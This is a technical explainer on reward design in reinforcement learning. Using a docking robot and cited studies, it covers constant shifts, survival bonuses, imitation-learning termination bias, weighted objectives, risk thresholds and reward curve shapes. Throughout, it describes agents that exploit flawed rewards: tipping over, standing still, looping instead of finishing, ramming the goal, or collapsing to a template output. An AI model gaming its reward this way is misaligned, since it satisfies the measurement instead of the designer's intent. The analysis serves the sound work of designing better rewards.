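The subtraction removes the incentive to loiter, but tipping over now scores 40 more than wandering. The robot would still do better to keep going if it could dock within about 130 steps. Early in training, however, it has never docked, so it learns to tip over instead. Once it does that reliably, it has little chance of discovering the dock.

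Adding a constant c to every step of an episode that lasts T steps adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to its return. If every policy produces episodes of the same length, this shifts every return equally and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If a policy can change T, a positive constant rewards longer episodes and a negative one rewards shorter episodes. According to Knox, a constant shift leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Endless tasks and tasks with fixed-length episodes meet this condition, but typical tasks with a goal or a way to fail do not.

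The last column of the table shows that the shift is harmless if the designer also adds c/(1 − γ) at every ending, as if the constant continued forever afterwards. Every return is then exactly 100 lower than under the original reward. The calculation is the same as for a constant potential that drops to zero when the episode ends.

### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Some of the clearest evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, where nobody chooses the reward's sign on purpose. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's recorded actions from the agent's own. It outputs D, the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is a function of D. Two common choices are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

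*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows with a three-state example that the positive form can reward an agent for not copying the expert. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent can instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the first move before going to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.48 for the last and almost nothing for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour.

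They then removed the imitation by fixing the discriminator at D = 0.5, which gives the agent the same positive reward for every action. On Hopper, where surviving is much of the task, this agent scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is any good. On robot-arm tasks, where the goal was to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, agents trained with a positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

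One remedy in imitation learning is to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, which most methods implicitly set to zero. If the expert's episodes end, the agent is then rewarded for ending its own.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how high the discount factor γ must be for looping to earn more than finishing. With a perfect discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other, an agent one step from the goal earns R by finishing. Alternating indefinitely between a wrong action and a right one earns γR + γ³R + …, which is γR/(1 − γ²). This is larger than R whenever γ is above 0.618, and the values used in practice are far higher.

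They also tested tasks with several ways to end an episode. In one task, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red door counts as success. They compared the two common rewards, Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, and a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. The table gives the share of successful test runs, from three training runs with 20 tests each.

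| Reward | Empty room | Locked door and key | Red door of four | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no imitation | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward after the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

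The agent with a constant negative reward solved the empty room every time, because the goal was the only exit. With four doors, it went to the nearest one, which was sometimes red. The learned reward for ending the episode also did poorly with four doors. Jena and colleagues suggest that it made ending the episode attractive whichever door the agent used.

The always-positive reward clearly fails. The neutral reward's lead over the negative one is small, given that there were only three training runs. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a reward that can take either sign is mostly negative early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions. Agents may therefore learn to end episodes early before they learn anything else.

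### Bonuses for staying alive

Designers of walking tasks deliberately add a positive reward for each step. In the standard Humanoid benchmark, a simulated body receives 5 for each step it has not fallen. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps therefore earns about 5,000, less a small penalty for effort. Earlier work had counted the task as solved at a score of 5,280. The paper's own method, which adjusts a simple controller by trying random changes, repeatedly found policies that stood still for the whole episode. The paper removed the bonus during training and restored it only for the final scores. *ClipUp* (2020) and *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) describe the same behaviour and the same remedy.

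These bonuses can be useful. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, running the training ten times for each value, and tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best walking. With 0 the walker learned to fall forward, and with 5 it balanced and never took a step. The right value lies between these two failures, but it can't be worked out from the task description.

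How much a walker needs a survival bonus also depends on the rest of the setup. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), agents without a survival bonus learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but failed when it did not. Ending the episode already penalised a fall, because the agent lost the forward reward it could have earned afterwards. Survival bonuses are still used. The humanoid controller in *HuMBLE* (October 2026) receives a constant survival reward, partly to keep its total reward positive.

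### Constant shifts when the episode length is fixed

The condition about episode length predicts that a constant should do no harm in a task that always lasts the same number of steps. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested this while comparing forms of reward for agents that defend a computer network. Every episode lasted 100 steps, whatever the agent did.

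They used two simulators, Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE, with 13. They trained each agent 25 times and tested it over 1,000 episodes. To compare agents fairly, they ignored the training reward and counted compromised machines, including any that the attacker took and the defender recovered within a single step. Lower scores are better:

| Reward per step | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
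|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| −1 in the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Many penalties, including the cost of actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, both rewards that included the +1 led to an optimal policy in all 25 runs, while neither detailed penalty scheme did in any run. The reward based only on the worst outcome failed because it gives the defender less to learn from as the defender improves.

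The advantage in MiniCAGE is small, and agents trained with the simple +1 let the attacker disrupt the operational server, its main target, 0.28 times per episode, against 0.03 for the standard reward. However, they kept the attacker mostly on ordinary users' machines, which Bates and colleagues consider the better defence. The researchers also note that simple rewards work here partly because each episode starts in or near the desired state, an uncompromised network. The docking robot, by contrast, starts far from its goal.

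All the poor rewards were negative and all the good ones had a positive part, so the sign might have explained the difference. To check, they subtracted 1 from the best-known simple reward, giving 0 for a safe network and −1 otherwise, and trained on a network of ten machines. The shifted reward did about as well as the original. With the order of moves randomised and decoys available, it scored 1.22 and the original scored 0.99, while the detailed penalties scored above 6. Replacing the penalty for each compromised machine with a reward for each safe one also made little difference.

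At first, a wider range of shifts produced large differences in learning, even though the optimal policy was the same for every shift. The algorithm trains one network to choose actions and another to predict the return, and the standard code caps the size of their combined update. A state that earns −c at every step has a value of −c/(1 − γ), so a shift of 1.5 at γ = 0.92 gives −18.75. Errors in predicting such large values used up most of the cap, so the network that chose actions hardly changed. With separate networks, separate caps and some further tuning, nearly every run in the simpler setting reached the optimum for every shift, as long as the order of moves was fixed. In the hardest setting, results remained uneven, and the largest shift did worst.

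### What a very large bonus costs

Any bonus above the minimum set by the finishing condition discourages loitering, but a very large one puts large numbers into the predicted return, as a large shift does, and makes the return noisier. If the robot docks in half of its attempts, a bonus of 100 gives the return a standard deviation of about 50, and a bonus of 1,000 gives about 500. The number of episodes needed to average out noise grows with the square of the standard deviation, so with the larger bonus the agent needs about a hundred times as many episodes to detect the same small gain from smoother driving. Clipping the reward would shrink these numbers, but it would also change what the agent is rewarded for.

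Even a perfect learner would behave differently, because discounting makes a large bonus a strong reason to hurry. Suppose the docking robot can reach the dock in ten smooth steps at the proper speed, or in nine if it gives up all its smoothness and speed compliance. Its average proximity on the way is 0.8.

| Bonus | Ten careful steps | Nine rushed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 94.8 |
| 1,000 | 913.0 | 917.0 |

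With the larger bonus, saving a single step adds more to the return than all the other components add on the way, so they no longer influence the approach.

Time pressure also encourages a robot to do only what triggers the bonus, which may be less than the designer intended. If the code registers docking as soon as two contacts touch, ramming the dock earns the bonus. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in simulated robots whose only objective was to reach a goal position as soon as possible. The humanoid lunged at the target at high speed and fell on arrival, and a robot arm overshot. A success rate that counts any visit to the goal would have recorded both as successes.

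They changed the test so that an arrival counts only after the agent has stayed at the goal for several steps in a row. In the humanoid task and one of the arm-pushing tasks, larger networks increased the time the agent spent at the goal only after this change. A four-legged robot in a maze did well without the change because it is stable enough to arrive at full speed without falling. For the docking robot, the equivalent would be to give the bonus only after the connection has held for, say, ten steps.

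## Relative weights as exchange rates

The relative weights of reward components set the exchange rate between them, which is how much of one component the agent will give up for a unit of another. The docking robot's reward has a weight of 0.5 on proximity and 0.2 on speed compliance, so one unit of speed compliance is worth 0.4 units of proximity. The robot therefore gains by ignoring the speed limit whenever this raises its proximity by more than 0.4 for each unit of compliance lost. A terminal bonus also competes with the rewards an agent can collect before it finishes. Leaving discounting aside, the robot's bonus of 100 is worth 500 steps of perfect speed compliance.

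Only the ratios between weights matter, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A component's influence depends on both its weight and how far the agent can change it, so weights that add up to 1 are easy to misread as shares of importance. Suppose smoothness has a weight of 0.3 and proximity a weight of 0.5. If every reasonable way of driving scores between 0.95 and 1 on smoothness, that component can alter the reward by at most 0.015 per step, whereas a rise in proximity from 0.2 to 0.95 alters it by 0.375.

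*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a case in which a weighted sum is exactly right. A mining company digs up several minerals, and each weight is the day's price per kilo. The prices convert every kilo into money, so nobody has to decide which mineral matters more. Smooth motion has no market price, so a robot's designer has to choose a weight for it.

### Where behaviour flips

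A policy's expected return is a weighted sum, so it changes linearly as the designer raises one weight and holds the others fixed. The slope of that line is the policy's return on the component. The best achievable return is the highest of these lines at each weight, which makes it a piecewise-linear, convex function whose slope increases from left to right. The same policy is optimal along each straight piece, and the optimal policy changes at the corners.

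Of the three behaviours compared so far for the docking robot, waiting beside the dock is best if the bonus is below 97.5, docking in ten careful steps is best from there up to about 563, and docking in nine rushed steps is best above that. Raising the bonus from 110 to 550 therefore doesn't change which behaviour is best, but raising it from 550 to 580 does.

If training finds the best policy each time, raising one weight while the others stay fixed never lowers that component's return, but the size of any increase is hard to predict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who wants to double a power plant's average output and finds that doubling the weight on output does not achieve this.

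Equal changes in a weight can change behaviour by different amounts. Suppose an agent can choose any speed x from 0 to 1, and its steadiness is 1 − x². With weight w on speed and 1 − w on steadiness, the best speed is w/(2(1 − w)), up to the maximum of 1. Doubling w from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the speed from 0.21 to 0.75, a factor of 3.5. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it by only 0.07, and above two thirds the weight has no further effect. Das and Dennis (1997) noted more generally, in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, that evenly spread weights do not produce evenly spread trade-offs.

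Designers usually train an agent, watch it, adjust the weights and train again. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because designers stop at the first acceptable result and don't learn what the untried weights would have produced. The paper cites two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly without losing much torque. The first study got acceptable results with a single reward. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some better policies.

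### Compromises that no weights select

Some compromises are out of reach however long the designer searches. In a second mining example from the 2014 survey, one site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has both but in smaller amounts. The owner prefers the third site because it supplies customers of both kinds. Suppose the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weight w on the first mineral and 1 − w on the second, the returns are:

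| w | First mineral only (10, 0) | Both (4, 4) | Second mineral only (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The mixed site scores 4 whatever the weights, and the better of the other two sites scores at least 5, so the agent never picks the mixed site. If a designer sees the agent digging only the second mineral and raises w from 0.49 to 0.51, the agent switches to digging only the first.

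If the mixed site yielded (6, 6), it would be the best choice for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can favour the mixed site only if that site lies above the straight line between the two extremes, which passes through (5, 5). All three sites are on the Pareto front in both versions, meaning that no other site is at least as good on both minerals and better on one. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means sliding that line outwards until it last touches the set of available policies. The line never touches parts of the front that curve inwards, so linear scalarisation, which combines objectives into a weighted sum, misses every policy there.

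Das and Dennis's paper made this limitation well known in engineering design, and reinforcement learning researchers now treat it as settled. For example, *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions only for completeness that linear methods cannot learn one of the policies in its test problem.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how many optimal trade-offs an agent can find when trained on a weighted sum of rewards. The agent steers a submarine that loses 1 for every step and can collect one of ten treasures, which are worth more the farther away they are. Each treasure is an optimal trade-off between value and time, and the front is concave. They trained the agent with eleven weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum found two of the ten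 trade-offs: the nearest treasure, one step away, and the farthest, nineteen steps away. An algorithm that learns a set of trade-offs at once found nine.

The flip happens at a weight of about 0.30 on treasure. The discounted returns are (1, −1) for the nearest treasure and (18.61, −8.64) for the farthest, so at that weight both score about −0.4. One of the treasures in between, with returns of (6.78, −7.46), scores about −3.2 there. The usual summary measure is hypervolume, the area that the solutions found cover, measured from a poor reference point. It hardly drops when the treasures in between are missing, since the two extremes alone reached 97% of the full front's value.

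In a second task, with three objectives and an unknown front, Shah and Jeewa trained with 64 weightings and obtained at most 14 different trade-offs. Most of the computing time went on weightings that led to a solution they already had. They also tried a non-linear rule that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With it they found three of the ten treasures in the first task, but fewer trade-offs than with the weighted sum in the second.

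### Randomising between extremes

Defenders of weighted sums reply that an agent can mix policies. A miner who flips a coin each time to choose between the two specialised sites gets (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both minerals. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may be random, maximising weighted sums over all possible weights finds every policy that no other beats on all objectives at once. If policies must be deterministic, this method may miss some. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the result for random policies geometrically. For discounted returns and policies that depend only on the current state, the achievable returns form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents.

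The agent may not need to flip a coin. The 2014 survey adapts an example in which one state offers three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. At γ = 0.99, always taking the third action returns 100 on each objective, while alternating between the first two returns about 151 and 149. Where an agent can alternate like this within a single run, every run is balanced and the reply succeeds.

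Even at w = 0.5, the reward does not favour the balanced mixture, because both specialised sites and every mixture of them score 5. At any other weight, only one of the extremes is optimal. An agent that maximises the weighted sum can therefore settle on either extreme, and the designer has to impose the even mixture by some other means.

Judging a policy by its average yield can also be misleading. Suppose a run is only as good as the smaller of its two yields. The coin-flipping miner's average yield is (5, 5), which scores 5, but every run yields (10, 0) or (0, 10) and scores 0. The mixed site scores 4 every time. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the usefulness of the average outcome from the average usefulness of each outcome. Maximising either one gives the same policy if usefulness is a weighted sum, but can give very different policies otherwise. The average outcome matters to a commuter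 whose flexible employer lets them make up for late days with early ones, but if each late arrival brings a fine, every day counts separately. Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object to a random choice of medicine, and they rule out any reservoir policy that might open the gates and flood the town below.

A preference about single runs is hard to express as a reward for each step. In an example from the 2014 survey, an agent must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5), and its final score is the smaller of its two totals. If it has already collected (5, 0), the second option is better, because it brings the totals to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). If it has collected (3, 3), the first is better, because (7, 7) beats (3, 8). Under fixed weights the agent makes the same choice in both cases, since its past rewards add the same amount to each option.

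### How much risk a reward accepts

The same arithmetic applies to outcomes that are uncertain. Suppose a robot receives 100 for success, loses 20 for a crash and gets 0 for staying put. If an attempt ends in a crash with probability p, its expected return is

100(1 − p) − 20p = 100 − 120p

Suppose a robot's reward is +100 for success and −20 for a crash, and a manoeuvre crashes with probability p. The expected reward for attempting it is 100(1 − p) − 20p, which is positive as long as p is below 100/120, or 83%. A robot that maximises this reward will attempt a manoeuvre that fails four times out of five if the safe alternative earns 0. At 83%, the reward's indifference point, the gamble and the safe alternative have the same expected reward. Most designers who choose these weights probably don't have that figure in mind. Researchers have run the same calculation on published rewards for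 self-driving cars.

To find the penalty that matches a given limit, the designer sets the expected return to zero and solves for the penalty, which gives 100(1 − p)/p:

| Highest acceptable chance of a crash | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 |

The safe alternative is rarely worth exactly 0. If it is worth V, the robot makes the attempt when p is below (100 − V)/120. Suppose the docking robot can crash while docking, with a penalty of 20. Under its original reward, waiting beside the dock is worth 97.5, so it accepts a crash risk of only up to 2%. If the designer turns the proximity reward into a potential to discourage loitering, waiting is worth 50 and the robot accepts a risk of up to 42%, although the crash penalty is unchanged. With a time penalty that makes waiting worth −30, the robot prefers even a certain crash to waiting.

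Large penalties can also make learning harder. With a reward of 100 for success and a penalty of 9,900 for a crash, a beginner that crashes in half of its attempts loses 4,900 per attempt on average, so it may learn to stay put before it learns to drive. A skilled robot crashes too rarely to learn from its crashes. If its true risk is 1%, it has a 37% chance of making 100 attempts without a crash. Dividing every reward by 100 keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 and doesn't make the crash risk any easier to estimate.

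### Two experiments on changing the weights

All of these results assume that training finds the best policy for the given weights. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (July 2026) show in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (16 rules of the notation), readability (15 measures of complexity) and fidelity to a reference diagram. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the output was not a valid diagram. The model produced four candidates for each description, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

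Rombach and colleagues compared equal weights with rewards that put 60% on one component and 20% on each of the others. The table gives the score on the component that received the extra weight, averaged over the valid diagrams for 105 new descriptions. Both models had first learned from example diagrams.

| Component with 60% | Llama, equal weights | Llama, 60% | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, 60% |
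|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Fidelity | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

Extra weight lowered Llama's score on every component it was meant to raise. Qwen gained only on readability, and that gain came with a 0.079 drop on syntax.

A changed exchange rate cannot explain the fall in Llama's syntax score. Going by the published figures, with an invalid output counted as −1, the syntax-heavy model earns about 0.32 on the syntax-heavy reward, while the model trained with equal weights would earn about 0.81. Training with the syntax-heavy reward therefore failed to reach a model that scores far higher on it. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the four candidates often hardly differed on the dominant component, so training ranked them mostly by noise.

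It is unclear how often this happens, because the study reports one trained model per setting. It includes two mathematically identical equal-weight rewards, computed by separate code, and Llama's syntax scores under them differed by 0.059. When Llama started without the example diagrams, the same two rewards gave 0.839 and 0.664, though the first score comes from only 39 valid diagrams. A collapse to about 0.66 can therefore also happen with equal weights. From that starting point, the syntax-heavy reward gave 0.769, better than one of the equal-weight versions, but on just 26 valid diagrams. The study also tried only one degree of imbalance, three to one to one.

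The penalty for invalid output is also a weight, and for Qwen it mattered more than the other three. When Rombach and colleagues removed it and kept equal weights, Qwen produced nearly the same simple structure for every description. Its readability rose to 0.964 and its syntax fell to 0.750, with almost no variation. With invalid outputs counted as 0, this template receives a reward of about 0.75, only slightly less than the 0.76 or so for the more varied model trained with the penalty.

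The simulated arm of Selder and colleagues was far less sensitive. They trained up to seven policies per setting and varied one weight at a time. In the button-pressing task without an effort penalty, bonus weights of 0.5, 8, 50 and 100 all gave 100% success. A weight of 0.25 mostly failed, with the finger approaching the button but not pressing it. Success was therefore constant over a wide range of weights and dropped sharply at the low end. The task's rules suggest that this is because a correct press starts the next trial, usually with a different target button. The finger then loses a position with almost no distance penalty, and the bonus has to outweigh that loss.

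Large bonuses slowed learning, as expected from their effect on the size of the predicted return. Training settled after 12 million steps with a bonus weight of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 hardly affected success, although with low values the arm sometimes hit the button with the back of the hand and needed several tries.

The distance term and the bonus both reward moving towards the button, so their exchange rate seldom forces the agent to choose between them. The effort penalty conflicts with both, because an arm uses the least effort when it hangs still. Selder and colleagues compared four formulas for effort, with the bonus at 8 and the distance weight at 1. With most of the formulas, success began to fall once the effort weight reached about 2. Above 10, agents trained with three of the four could no longer do the task or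 pressed only the nearest button, and with one formula the arm did not move at all.

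## Choosing a range and a curve for each component

A weight multiplies a measurement that the designer has already scaled by choosing a range and a bounding function, usually before training. Both choices affect how much reward an improvement adds, so they change how much gain in one component offsets a loss in another, even if the listed weights stay the same.

### The range as a second weight

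Suppose the docking robot's proximity is 1 − d/R, where d is its distance from the dock and R is the range. With R = 10 metres and a weight of 0.5, each metre gained is worth 0.05 per step. With R = 100 metres, it is worth 0.005. If smoothness keeps its weight of 0.3, the robot would give up a sixth of its smoothness score to be one metre closer under the short range, and a sixtieth under the long one. This trade-off depends only on the ratio of proximity's weight to its range, so restoring it at 100 metres would take a weight of 5.

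An engineer who moves the robot from a small room to a warehouse has a good reason to lengthen the range, because every distance beyond 10 metres would otherwise score 0. But the longer range also cuts the effective weight on proximity by 90%, which is easy to overlook.

The width of a curve, which sets how much error it tolerates, also creates incentives. *HuMI* (Nai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to follow recorded human movements, using exponentials of the squared error as rewards. Existing controllers missed their targets by 4 to 6 cm, too much for fine work with the hands. When only the tolerance on the hands was tightened, the robot neglected the coordination of its whole body and became less stable. *HuMI* therefore used a tolerance that tightens when the hand should be moving slowly, as in a final grasp, and loosens when it should be moving fast. It also had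 to delay the emphasis on hand precision until the robot had learned stable movement.

### Where common curves are steep and where they are flat

A component influences behaviour only where its curve has a slope. The simplest curve is a straight line with cut-offs. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of simulated benchmark tasks, rewards a running cheetah with its speed divided by 10 m/s, limited to between 0 and 1. Each extra metre per second adds 0.1 to the reward up to 10 m/s, and more speed beyond that adds nothing. A cheetah running backwards gets 0, the same as one standing still.

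The exponential exp(−d²/σ²) is flat at the target, steepest at about 0.7σ and nearly flat again beyond 2.5σ. The curve 1 − tanh(d/s) is steepest at the target and flattens with distance. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, a 2025 paper, rewards a simulated quadcopter with 15 × (1 − tanh(d/0.8)), where d is its distance from the goal in metres. Ten centimetres from the goal, the reward is 1.9 below its maximum of 15, but four metres away it is only about 0.001.

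The Control Suite builds most of its rewards with a function called tolerance, which returns 1 while a measurement lies within chosen bounds. Outside them the output falls smoothly, reaching a value the designer chooses at a set distance called the margin. Some of the available curves reach exactly zero at the margin and others never do. The later version described in *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2020) offers seven shapes with very different tails. If the output is 0.1 at a margin of 1 metre, a bell-shaped curve falls to a billionth at 3 metres, while a Lorentzian, 1/(1 + 9d²) with d the distance outside the bounds in metres, still gives 0.012. Without a margin the function is a step. One pendulum task gives 1 within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 elsewhere, so the agent gains nothing by holding the pole upright instead of at 29 degrees.

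The next table shows what the docking robot would gain per step, at a weight of 0.5, from three small moves towards the dock.

| Curve | 5 m to 4 m | 1 m to 0.9 m | 0.1 m to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear over 10 m | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| exp(−d²/σ²), σ = 1 m | 0.0000001 | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| exp(−d²/σ²), σ = 0.1 m | 0 | 0 | 0.316 |
| 1 − tanh(d/1 m) | 0.0003 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 1/(1 + d²) | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.005 |

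With σ = 1 m, closing the last 10 cm adds 0.005 to the reward per step. A 2% drop in smoothness subtracts 0.006, so a robot that needs jerky corrections to close the gap gets more reward by staying 10 cm away. With σ = 0.1 m, closing the same 10 cm adds more than the entire smoothness component, but at 1 m proximity is around 10⁻⁴⁴ and the robot has no signal to follow. Adding the two exponentials, each with a weight of 0.25, is a simple compromise. Moving from 1 m to 0.9 m then adds 0.019, and closing the last 10 cm adds 0.16.

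The bend of a curve also affects whether steady or uneven performance scores higher. With σ = 1 m, a robot that is always 1 metre off scores 0.37 per step, while one that is exactly on target half the time and 2 metres off the other half averages 0.51. A linear curve scores the two equally. Close to the target, the exponential bends the other way, so a steady 25 cm error scores higher (0.94) than alternating between 0 and 50 cm (0.89).

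### Flat spots and what fills them

Bora (2026) proves in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that the flat top of the exponential is enough to cause a persistent error. If a robot that should stand still drifts at a small speed v, its exponential reward falls by roughly v²/σ². Any side benefit proportional to v therefore exceeds this loss at low enough speeds. Suppose σ is 0.5 m/s and drifting makes balance easier, which adds 0.4 to the reward for each metre per second. The best policy is then to drift at about 5 cm/s.

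Bora's simulated humanoid, trained with this curve, crept forward whenever it was told to stand still. At σ = 0.5, the tracking term still gave 0.85 of its maximum at a drift of 0.2 m/s. Adding a cost proportional to absolute speed, with a weight of 1.5 and applied only during commands to stand still, reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. This works because the slope of the cost stays constant all the way to zero speed. The evidence comes from a single robot, but the proof applies to any smooth curve that peaks at the target.

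If a reward leaves out a measurement, it is flat across that measurement's whole range. When Bora removed the penalty on the humanoid's waist joint for rough terrain, the waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. This policy's training statistics looked better than the corrected policy's, with an average reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and a fall rate of 2.8% against 5.3%.

A reward curve that is flat far from the target can leave the agent with no incentive to start moving towards it. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) used exponential rewards for following a commanded velocity, alongside penalties for behaviour that tends to end the episode. With the exponential tracking reward alone, the robot stayed timid and never crossed its obstacle. The flat tail is plausibly part of the cause, because a hesitating robot is far from its commanded speed. The researchers added a bonus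 for any forward speed within a band around the command.

### Changing the width

Several recent systems vary the width instead of searching for one that suits every situation. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to walk to a target and place its gripper precisely. The position error changes by a factor of about a thousand within an episode, so they made the width depend on the error. The final policy had average errors of 3.2 cm and 6.8 degrees under lunar gravity. A width that depends only on the current error is equivalent to a new fixed curve. For example, if σ² is proportional to the error d, exp(−d²/σ²) becomes exp(−d/k) for some constant k, which has a steep centre and a longer tail.

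The best width also differs between tasks. In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) found that each fixed width worked well for some of a humanoid's movements and badly for others, while a width that adapted during training came close to the best result on all of them. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) narrows σ linearly during training so that the robot learns the rough motion first and refines it later. Such schedules change the reward while the policy is still learning, and the plasma experiments described below show that this can cancel the benefit.

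### Saturation

A component saturates when it is so close to its limit that further improvement adds almost no reward. The agent's effort then shifts to the components that can still increase. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use this on purpose, with a reward term for how near the robot's body is to the target that saturates once the body is close enough. From then on, most of the remaining gains come from moving the arm, so the robot changes from walking to reaching without an explicit switch.

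In language-model training, researchers have tried to speed up that shift of effort by moving weight towards rewards with more room to improve. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) tests this with one reward for correct answers and one for length, and an exponent that sets how strongly the weight moves. Larger exponents generally lowered the length reward. Exponents above 0 generally improved correctness compared with 0, but correctness did not rise steadily with the exponent. Among the settings tested on a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.5 gave the best average over five mathematical benchmarks. Each setting had only one training run.

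*Focal Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics, in which a judge scores each answer on several criteria. It also proves that comparisons between answers cannot reveal how saturated a criterion is. If the judge raises every score by the same amount, the differences between answers don't change, but the room for improvement shrinks. The method therefore needs the judge's absolute scores.

When a reward saturates at the bad end of its range, a poor result and a catastrophic one earn almost the same reward. An exponential with σ = 1 m gives almost nothing at either 5 or 50 metres. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trains language models to predict how long disruptions last. One of its rewards is 1 − (error/δ)^α, cut off at zero, where δ is a tolerance, so errors of δ and 10δ both earn 0.

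The paper bounds the reward because the negative of the error can take very large values that destabilise training. Using the negative of the error would also give a model a higher reward for writing something unreadable whenever it expects to miss by more than δ, because an answer that the software cannot read counts as an error of δ.

Bounding also limits the damage any one component can do. With an unbounded penalty of d², a single faulty reading of 100 metres subtracts 10,000 from the docking robot's reward, as much as a hundred docking bonuses add. A bounded component with a weight of 0.5 can change the reward by at most 0.5 per step, and the discounted return by at most 50 over an endless episode at γ = 0.99. Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, as DeepMind did for its Atari agents, gives similar but cruder protection. *HuMBLE* subtracts a quadratic penalty from each exponential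 so that larger deviations keep lowering the reward, but this removes the lower bound. A designer can instead keep the bound and end the episode with a penalty once the error passes a threshold.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

Components between 0 and 1 can be averaged or multiplied, and the result stays between 0 and 1. Multiplication makes it much harder for a good score to make up for a bad one. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) proposes the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n components. Without the root, the product shrinks as components are added. Ten components at 0.9 have a product of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.9.

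Another option is a soft minimum, which gives most of the influence to the worst component. The usual formula for components x₁ to xₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ is

Σ wᵢ·xᵢ·exp(α·xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ·exp(α·xᵢ)

With α = 0 this is the weighted average. As α becomes more negative, the result approaches the smallest component. The table compares the rules for two equally weighted components, with α = −5.

| Components | Average | Product | Geometric mean | Soft minimum |
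|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.308 | 0.112 |
| 1.00 and 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.110 |
| 0.35 and 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.035 | 0.187 | 0.156 |

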